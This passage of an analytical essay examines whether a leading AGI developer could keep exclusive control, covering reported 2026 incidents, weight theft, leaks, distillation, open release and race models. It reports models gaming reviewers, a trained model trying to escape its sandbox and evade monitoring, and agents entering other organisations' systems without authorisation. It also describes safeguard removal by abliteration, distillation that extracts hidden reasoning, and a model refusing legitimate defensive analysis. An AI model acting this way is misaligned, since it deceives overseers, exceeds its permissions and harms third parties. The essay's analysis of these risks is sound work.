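| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | It plans to start in January at the earliest |

Anthropic made its first two interventions before anyone knew about the incidents. Both dealt with models that earned rewards by cheating. In February, staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. The company removed the habit by rolling the model back three days, then changed the environments that had caused it. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. It later discovered that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings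 as false alarms.

Anthropic also tested whether flawed training environments could lead to behaviour like that in the summer's incidents. It trained a large model on 80 real environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model then tried to leave its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and get around monitoring in order to score well. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as serious. Anthropic suspects that leftover flaws in its environments contributed to its real incidents, but it has not shown this. If it is right, losing control of what a model learns in training also makes a developer more likely to lose control of which systems the model reaches.

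OpenAI's August measures involved two separate problems. The July incident involved an unreleased model other than Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI slowed Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. It reached that conclusion the night before the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. A threshold written in advance changed what OpenAI did, although the company also began rewriting the framework that month.

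On August 14, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Within three months, however, Anthropic had delayed its next model.

OpenAI supported Astra's release partly with tests that offered a model a tempting way to go outside its task. In the tests that simulated the original evaluation, Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. Before the end of the month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope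 in internal tests.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after pausing both in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, but no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

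The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had also found several vulnerabilities during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told both groups that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

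StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company decided to require better alignment and better protection of its weights before training another generation. No incident prompted the November delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research runs are continuing, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

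Anthropic also adopted a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that the company itself decides which work is exempt. The two kinds of work are hard to separate, since a model that speeds up experiments can speed up both. Two weeks is also short compared with the three months it took Anthropic to notice what had happened in April.

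### How much control the developers had

These events are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the fourth premise. If a project chose what its system could reach, its agents would not have been on other organisations' systems. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity connected to its agents. Anthropic admits it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

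The models may also have been fairly easy to catch. Anthropic's preliminary investigation found that they pursued a narrow task recklessly and tended to explain away signs that the systems involved were real, but it did not describe a plan to escape for good. Anthropic took three months to find these models, and a capable model that was trying to stay hidden would presumably have taken longer.

On the other hand, the developers could still stop their models. The models ran on hardware the developers could switch off, and in the companies' published accounts the runs ended once staff acted to end them. The developers also went back to earlier versions, rebuilt the systems around their models and withheld a finished product. OpenAI's monitors missed the July activity but caught the September activity, so the company was learning. For an argument about takeoff, being able to stop and correct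 a system matters more than never making a mistake.

Being able to pause a model helps much less if nobody notices that it has more access than intended. A developer that finds out after three months can still pause the model, but the model will have had that access for three months. The developer also can't pause a copy that someone runs elsewhere from stolen weights. The evidence supports a weaker premise, that a project chooses where its system runs and can take access away, but doesn't always know how much access it has given.

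Outside reports also helped the companies find these failures. Hugging Face disclosed the July activity before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar failures. A single developer working in secret, far ahead of everyone else, would have had no such reports from rivals and might have kept missing its own failures.

The public has to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining, so nobody can confirm that it moved. The newsletter accepts that something probably moved, because Anthropic had already described the delay in its October 26 stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The published incidents are better evidence than the published pauses, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure.

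### Laws that reach internal use

Most legal duties begin when a company releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes the usual approach as requiring minimal disclosure about internal development and use, with most obligations starting at release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* argued in 2025 that some existing rules could in theory cover internal deployment, but noted that other experts saw a potential loophole. When OpenAI told the US government in August that it was delaying Astra, a White House official said the company had done so voluntarily.

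California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the clearest exception. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report "critical safety incidents". The act defines these incidents largely in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a developer might not have to report an agent that entered another company's systems without hurting anyone.

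The European Union's AI Act covers internal use less directly. Its duties for general-purpose models apply once a company puts a model on the European market. The act's introductory text says these duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this exemption covers a model that a company uses only to help build its next one.

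Neither law requires a company to get permission before its staff start using a new model. Amodei has proposed a federal law that would go further. According to UA.News, it would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run and again before using a model internally, and to report serious incidents publicly. A regulator could also ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. A ban on release alone would not affect a system like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company never planned to release.

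## Theft, leaks and open release

The argument's fifth premise is that, for a time, nobody else has the system or one as capable. A rival could build its own, which the next section discusses, but the original could also spread beyond its makers. Whoever has a copy decides what it can access and whether it keeps running.

A system can spread in at least four ways. An outsider could break in and steal the weights. Someone with legitimate access could leak them. A competitor could train its own model to imitate the system's answers, which is called distillation. Or the developer could publish the weights.

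| Route | What the receiver gets | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The exact model, though perhaps not the software or skills to run it well | Exclusive possession, possibly without knowing it |
| Leak | The exact model, and perhaps help from someone who knows how it works | Exclusive possession, and any say over who copies it next |
| Distillation | An imitation, best at whatever the copied answers cover | Part of its lead, but not its weights |
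| Open release | The exact model, usually with instructions and permission to change it | Any power to monitor, restrict or withdraw it |

The weights matter most because they contain the result of all the expensive work. RAND (2024), a research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that someone who has them needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use the model. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights file. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, a thief could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens with a stolen copy for what it cost to train the model.

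### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts and listed 38 ways to attack a developer, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | What it should withstand | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products, multifactor login |
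| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | The same basics applied everywhere, with outside reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, four layers |
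| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

An AGI would probably be a top-priority target for several governments, so level 5 matters most to this argument. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

In one example from RAND's summary of the study, an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and using a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, whereas the most capable state would have a more than 80% chance. These odds are for a single operation at one step of a theft, against a company with only basic protection. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65%.

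One natural advantage for developers is that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. If the file is 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out no more than 1 megabyte per second, copying it all would take about 23 days, during which somebody might notice. At 1 gigabyte per second it would take 33 minutes. Some of RAND's experts considered limits on transfer speed extremely useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

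The experts agreed about the lower levels but much less about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore informed judgements, and a company that meets the level 4 requirements can't be sure it would withstand the attackers that level is meant to stop.

### How secure the leading developers are

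On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to its questions.

Neither company disputed the rating in its reported response. Anthropic said that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. OpenAI said that security was among its main priorities and that it had many layers of protection, some using AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

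The report's sources are anonymous, but other evidence supports it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at level 3. As Gupta notes, Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods. It added that it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the required level.

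The rating measures how well the companies could resist an attack and doesn't show that anyone has stolen a model, as Newmoney's *Financial Times* points out. Few thefts of weights are publicly known. At the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights, and asked how they defend against such attempts. Khanna warned that a single theft could wipe out the American lead in AI, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

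The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model and, if so, a 20% chance that the public would have heard by now. Hearing of no theft should lower their estimate only from 30% to about 26%.

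Better security is possible but slow to build. Arnold (2025) argued in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years, while models were approaching human-level ability on a timeline of months. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to close the gap. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which describes what a developer would have to build, appeared in 2026.

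Stronger security also conflicts with the way developers use their newest models. Rosen said it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow development. Wide staff access gives an attacker more accounts and computers to target, but a company that thinks its lead is short will be reluctant to restrict that access.

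### Leaks by people with access

The best-known leak is that of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied, but about a week later somebody posted the files where anyone could download them. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it had no way to find or delete those already on people's computers. RAND counts LLaMA as one of the most capable models of its time, and describes "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of such a model leaking irreversibly. The other was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024 and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

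Both companies had given the weights to people outside. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly don't, because their customers send requests to models running on machines the developer controls or rents, and never receive the weights. The two cases are therefore better evidence that a leak can't be undone than that a closely held AGI would leak.

RAND's experts generally agreed that employees and contractors remain a significant risk. Some insisted that a company could not secure the weights without drastically cutting the number of people with access to them, for example to a few dozen or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the model through software that never gives them the full weights.

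Someone can also misuse a model without having its weights. In 2026 a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw to obtain a key for sending requests to its models. The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, and that for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and found that nobody had taken weights. It could respond that fast because the model was still on machines it controlled. If the contractors had taken the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from using the model.

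Know-how is even harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes techniques for improving AI systems as spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee might give one away in a short conversation or by leaving it visible on a screen. A rival that learned the technique would still have to build its own system, but might save months of research. Staff messages are therefore worth stealing too. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* (October 2026) that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff messaging service, through flaws in other companies' software.

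### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, people send many questions to one model (the teacher) and train another (the student) on the replies. Distillation has many legitimate uses, such as making a smaller and cheaper version of a company's own model.

Developers object when competitors do this secretly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. Anthropic attributes the largest to people affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in that campaign between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another.

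The campaign targeted Claude's reasoning as well as its answers. A model learns more from a worked solution than from the final answer alone, so Anthropic tries to hide its models' full reasoning. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Another laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method to extract the reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the successful ones on a larger scale.

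Anthropic can see the requests on its own servers, so its count of them is fairly credible. It is less able to judge how much the answers improved Qwen, because Alibaba did that training elsewhere, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting a competitor's progress as copied. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But Chinese developers also do a lot of their own research, and nobody outside these companies can easily tell how much of the progress came from each source.

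A distilled student is not a copy of its teacher. Its developer needs a capable model to start with, chips to train it, and enough of the teacher's answers to cover the abilities the developer wants. But Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when few of the exchanges concern those subjects, because general reasoning helps with them too. Anthropic also warns that the teacher's safeguards don't transfer to the student.

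For the first AGI, distillation is the easiest of these routes to block, because it requires access to the model's answers. Anthropic saw these campaigns only against models it offers to the general public, and saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer publicly. A developer that kept AGI for internal use could therefore prevent most distillation until it started selling access. But developers pay for their chips by selling access, so waiting could be expensive.

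### What a thief could do with the weights

A common reply to worries about theft is that stolen weights are useless without chips and people who know how to run them. Suppose a developer can run a million copies of its AGI at once on 100,000 chips, or ten per chip. A thief with 2,000 similar chips could run only 20,000 copies, a fiftieth as many.

This gap matters most for recursive self-improvement. AI research needs many copies of the model working as researchers, and they need chips for experiments and for training the next model. A thief with 2,000 chips could do far less research than the developer. The thief's progress probably wouldn't be fifty times slower, because extra researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. If progress rose with the square root of the number of copies, the developer would move about seven times faster. The stolen model would still fall behind quickly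 unless the thief could steal its successor too.

The gap matters much less for harm that requires only a few copies. If an AGI can explain how to make a dangerous virus, one copy is enough. Even for work that requires many copies, 20,000 is a large number. Working at human speed for 168 hours a week, they would do as many hours of work as 84,000 people with 40-hour weeks. RAND cites a statement by a former FBI director implying that China employs more than 175,000 hackers, so a thief with 2,000 chips could add labour equal to almost half that workforce.

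The gap doesn't help much with control either. If the system has aims that its developers didn't intend, the thief has the same problem but probably knows less about it, and may connect the system to the internet to get more use out of it. The developer can't monitor or stop the stolen copy. Being outnumbered fifty to one may limit the damage that copy does, but only if the developer's copies are behaving well and somebody uses them for defence.

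A shortage of skilled staff would hinder a thief less with AGI than with today's models. Running a very large model efficiently takes experienced engineers, but a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks could do much of that engineering once the thief had a few copies working. A shortage of chips would hinder a state less than a criminal gang. If the thief had 50,000 chips, the developer's advantage would be only two to one.

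*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, describes such a theft by a state. In early 2027, an American company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that greatly speeds up its research. The company's security is aimed at criminals and insiders (RAND's level 3), and it is not ready for a determined state. Chinese spies use an insider's access to copy the weights in pieces from many servers. A monitoring system detects the unusual traffic too late to stop the theft.

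China then has to get Agent-2 running efficiently with fewer chips than its rival. Within about a month, OpenBrain has used its own copies of Agent-2 to build a better model, Agent-3, so the stolen model matches the leading system only briefly. The theft's political effects last longer. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces closer to Taiwan. Later in the story, OpenBrain staff find evidence that their newest system is working against them, and the main argument against pausing it is that China is only about two months behind.

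The scenario is not evidence that any of this will happen, because its events are invented. But it describes a plausible way for theft to weaken early control even when the thief never catches up. The developer can still pause its own system but becomes much less willing to.

### Releasing a system on purpose

A developer might also give up control voluntarily. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala gives several reasons why people might let an AI act without confinement. They might expect to profit, or fear losing to competitors who give their own systems more freedom. They might be confident that the AI is safe, or think that confining it is wrong. Criminals or terrorists might want it to cause damage, and desperate people might think they have little to lose.

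Most of Sotala's reasons for letting a system act freely are also reasons to publish its weights, though a company can let it act freely on its own servers without publishing them. A company that is behind might release its model to win users from the leader, and one that believes its model is safe has less reason to hold it back. AI Frontiers notes that Mark Zuckerberg said in early 2024 that Meta would build AGI and open-source it, and that DeepSeek's representatives said much the same a year later. Governments may also want open release. The House Homeland Security Committee describes it as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent on China's models.

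Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that they trailed the frontier by about three months on average, down from about one year in its estimate a year earlier. Moonshot, a Chinese company, acknowledges that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. But it also reports that Kimi K3 did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

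These comparisons probably understate how long a developer has a system to itself, because outsiders can compare only the models they can test. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after that, the company has had a seven-month lead. That could be plenty of time if takeoff lasts weeks, but not if it lasts years.

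#### The case for open release

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. More than 70 companies eventually signed. OpenAI was not among the first but signed later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The letter argues that closed models are not automatically safe, because someone may breach them or they may fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on only a few of them increases these risks. The companies also argue that open models spread the benefits of AI more widely, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

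The argument about scrutiny is a good one. Much of the research on how training data affects behaviour used models whose weights the researchers could change and examine. Someone who can only send requests to a model can't search its internal activity for the features linked to bad behaviour, or fine-tune it freely to test how easily its safeguards fail. In 2026, several developers were slow to notice what their own agents had done, which also suggests that developers benefit from outside checks.

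Open models have also been useful for defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model refused because its safeguards couldn't distinguish the investigation from an attack. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack quickly. A closed developer could have prevented this by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, but Hugging Face needed help immediately and didn't have to ask anyone's permission to use GLM.

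The argument about power applies strongly to AGI, because a company with the only AGI could gain an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate it. Publishing the weights would end that monopoly, but it would not make everyone equal. A company with 100,000 chips could still run fifty times as many copies as one with 2,000, and most people couldn't run a frontier model at all.

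#### The case against

The main objection is that users can remove an open model's safeguards with a little further training. AI Frontiers reports that people did this to Meta's Llama 2 for about $200 in server fees. Another method, called abliteration, finds and removes whatever makes the model refuse. CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed on Hugging Face under the word "abliterated". Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, is more durable but can't remove abilities the developer wants the system to have.

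The developer also can't see what people do with an open model. Because requests to Claude go through Anthropic's servers, the company discovered that customers were using it for research that could support biological weapons, and was able to ban their accounts. Amodei, who didn't sign the letter, disagreed with its claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

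AI Frontiers argues that openly releasing AGI would help attackers more than defenders. The United States and its allies already have excellent virologists and security experts, whereas criminal groups usually don't, so giving both sides an AGI would reduce the defenders' advantage. The Hugging Face case partly answers this argument, because many defenders are companies without such experts. But the balance also depends on the kind of attack. A defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it within days and send the correction to everyone. Developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so a biological attacker with the same AGI could do great harm before the defence was ready.

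The arguments for and against open release can both be right, about different models. Publishing a model that is well behind the frontier helps researchers and small companies a lot and gives attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Publishing the first AGI would immediately end the developer's exclusive control, before anyone had much experience of how the system behaves. The developer couldn't take back a release, but if it withheld the weights, it could let outside researchers study the system on its own machines and still publish later.

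## Several projects at once

The fifth premise also requires the first project to stay ahead for a while, because a rival could build its own AGI instead of stealing one. The leading companies are close enough together to make such a lead doubtful.

If a second AGI follows within weeks, it may be unclear which came first. Experts could not agree on whether GPT-6 Astra qualified, and a company may take months to find out what its newest model can do. But the order matters less than having two developers. The second will choose its own training data, tools and network access, so the first developer's precautions will cover only its own system.

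### How long leads last

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that no model since has led for as long. OpenAI's o1 came closest, leading for just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median time in first place was about seven weeks.

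The seven-week figure is for individual models, and a company that replaces its own best model stays in front for longer. Still, the gaps between companies are small. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or about one point every three and a half weeks. At that rate, a rival two points behind is about seven weeks behind.

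Leads between countries last longer than leads between companies. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The leader's closest rival has therefore usually been another American company, and the US government could regulate both.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted the developers offering the best model available at some price and found that their number had risen from two to eight in three years. Most keep that position for only a few months. The count is better evidence about competition for customers than about who is closest to AGI, because a cheap model can qualify without being near the frontier.

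Unreleased models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, could make the public gaps between companies misleading. If every company keeps its models private for four months, the public gaps will still be about right. But if the leader waits six months and its rival waits one, the public figures will understate the lead by five months. A company close to AGI has good reasons to hold back its best model, including security and using it for research, so the public index could show a close race when one company is far ahead.

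### Whether one project could pull far ahead

A seven-week lead might be enough if a project could use it to get much further ahead. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. They disagreed about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". They continued the argument in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to it in 2014, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide to the exchange.

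Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depends on a fairly small number of deep insights. A system with enough of them could redesign itself, use each improvement to find the next, and become far more capable than the rest of the world. It wouldn't have to trade with anyone to get there, so a single small project might end up with most of the power.

Hanson thought that a capable mind needs too many separate skills and pieces of knowledge for one team to produce. Firms buy these from each other, copy them and hire away the people who have them. He pointed to earlier accelerations in economic growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry, in which no single group kept the gains to itself. He expected AI to speed up growth across many firms in the same way.

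The evidence since then is mixed. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that computing power turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky realized. This makes it hard for a small, obscure team to surprise everyone. The frequent changes at the top of Epoch's index also suggest that methods spread quickly, as Hanson expected. But one training method has produced models that translate, write programs and answer legal questions, which seems to fit Yudkowsky's emphasis on general insights better than Hanson's emphasis on many separate parts. Nobody has yet tested the central claim, about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

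In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compares how far ahead the leading project is with how long takeoff lasts. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably complete it before the second begins. If it lasts years, several projects will probably go through it together. If it lasts months, either could happen.

A short lead can be decisive, but only if takeoff is even shorter. If the leading project were seven weeks ahead and takeoff lasted three weeks, it would finish four weeks before its rival started. If takeoff lasted 18 months, the leader would be alone in takeoff for only about 9% of that time. A fixed lead also gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. A project seven weeks ahead is twice as capable as its rival if capability, on some scale, doubles every seven weeks, but 128 times as capable if capability doubles every week.

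This is a problem for people who rely on a slow takeoff to keep AI under control. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* covers a later debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual progress. Gradual progress would give people time to test weaker systems and involve governments, but the outcome would depend on ordinary economic and political competition, with "no real locus of control".

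### A model of the race

Rivals can also affect how carefully a project builds its system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of this.

Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with skipping precautions.

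After that, only the winner's safety, s, matters. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both teams know this, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.2. The weaker team could beat that with a safety level just under 0.3, and it would rather have a 30% chance of success than let its rival win. So the stronger team has to reduce its safety to 0.3. The weaker team would then have to give up safety entirely just to tie, which isn't worth doing. The stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

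If enmity is only 0.5, the stronger team can keep its safety at 0.6. The weaker team could still win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth just under 0.3 to it. But letting the stronger team win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the weaker team has no reason to take the risk. The chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the leading team's safety is its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Close races are therefore the most dangerous. With full enmity and a lead of only 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 90%.

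Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, all n teams choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But one time in n it would have won anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk for nothing. These effects balance when

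s = µ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, the answer is

s = x/(e × n − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
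| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every column. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

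The strangest result is that the race is safest when teams don't know how their capabilities compare. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to hurry. The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because µ is arbitrary and nobody can measure enmity on this scale. In the model, each team also chooses its level of safety once and can't react to what the others do, and the result about information depends heavily on this assumption.

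### What later models change

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. The further the leader gets, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If each firm learns of the other's actions slowly enough, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

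Knowing that a rival has stopped can therefore make a race safer, even if knowing how capable the rival is makes the race more dangerous. But when the firms only partly trust each other, getting news of a stop moderately faster can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first.

In a second model, firms can slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety research advances at a fixed speed and that disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of it. In the simplest version, the risk is then a constant rate λ. A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at rate α, its rival's lowers them at rate β, and safety research moves at a fraction g of full speed. The outcome depends on two cutoffs:

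- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, they might race or might both keep pace with safety research.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, always racing no longer makes sense, and keeping pace does.

For example, if α is 60% a year, β is 20% and g is a half, the cutoffs are 20% and 30% a year. Firms facing a 19% annual chance of disaster would still race, because the model includes only their own lost profits, not the harm to other people. Firms that cared about that harm would slow down at a lower risk.

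Public appeals might make a difference in the middle range, where both firms would prefer the slower outcome but neither can reach it by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain in this range when firms hide their models. A firm whose progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, and beyond a certain delay the slowdown collapses.

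*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives another reason the number of firms matters. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed, because each firm wants to reach AGI first. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers can help in some circumstances, and so can limits on resources or binding commitments.

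Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much racing speeds up takeoff. In the main example, three competing companies complete takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule made every company devote the same share of its computing power to capability research, and that share were chosen to maximize their joint payoff, takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%. The 18-month and 75% figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, so the example shows how large the effect could be under those assumptions.

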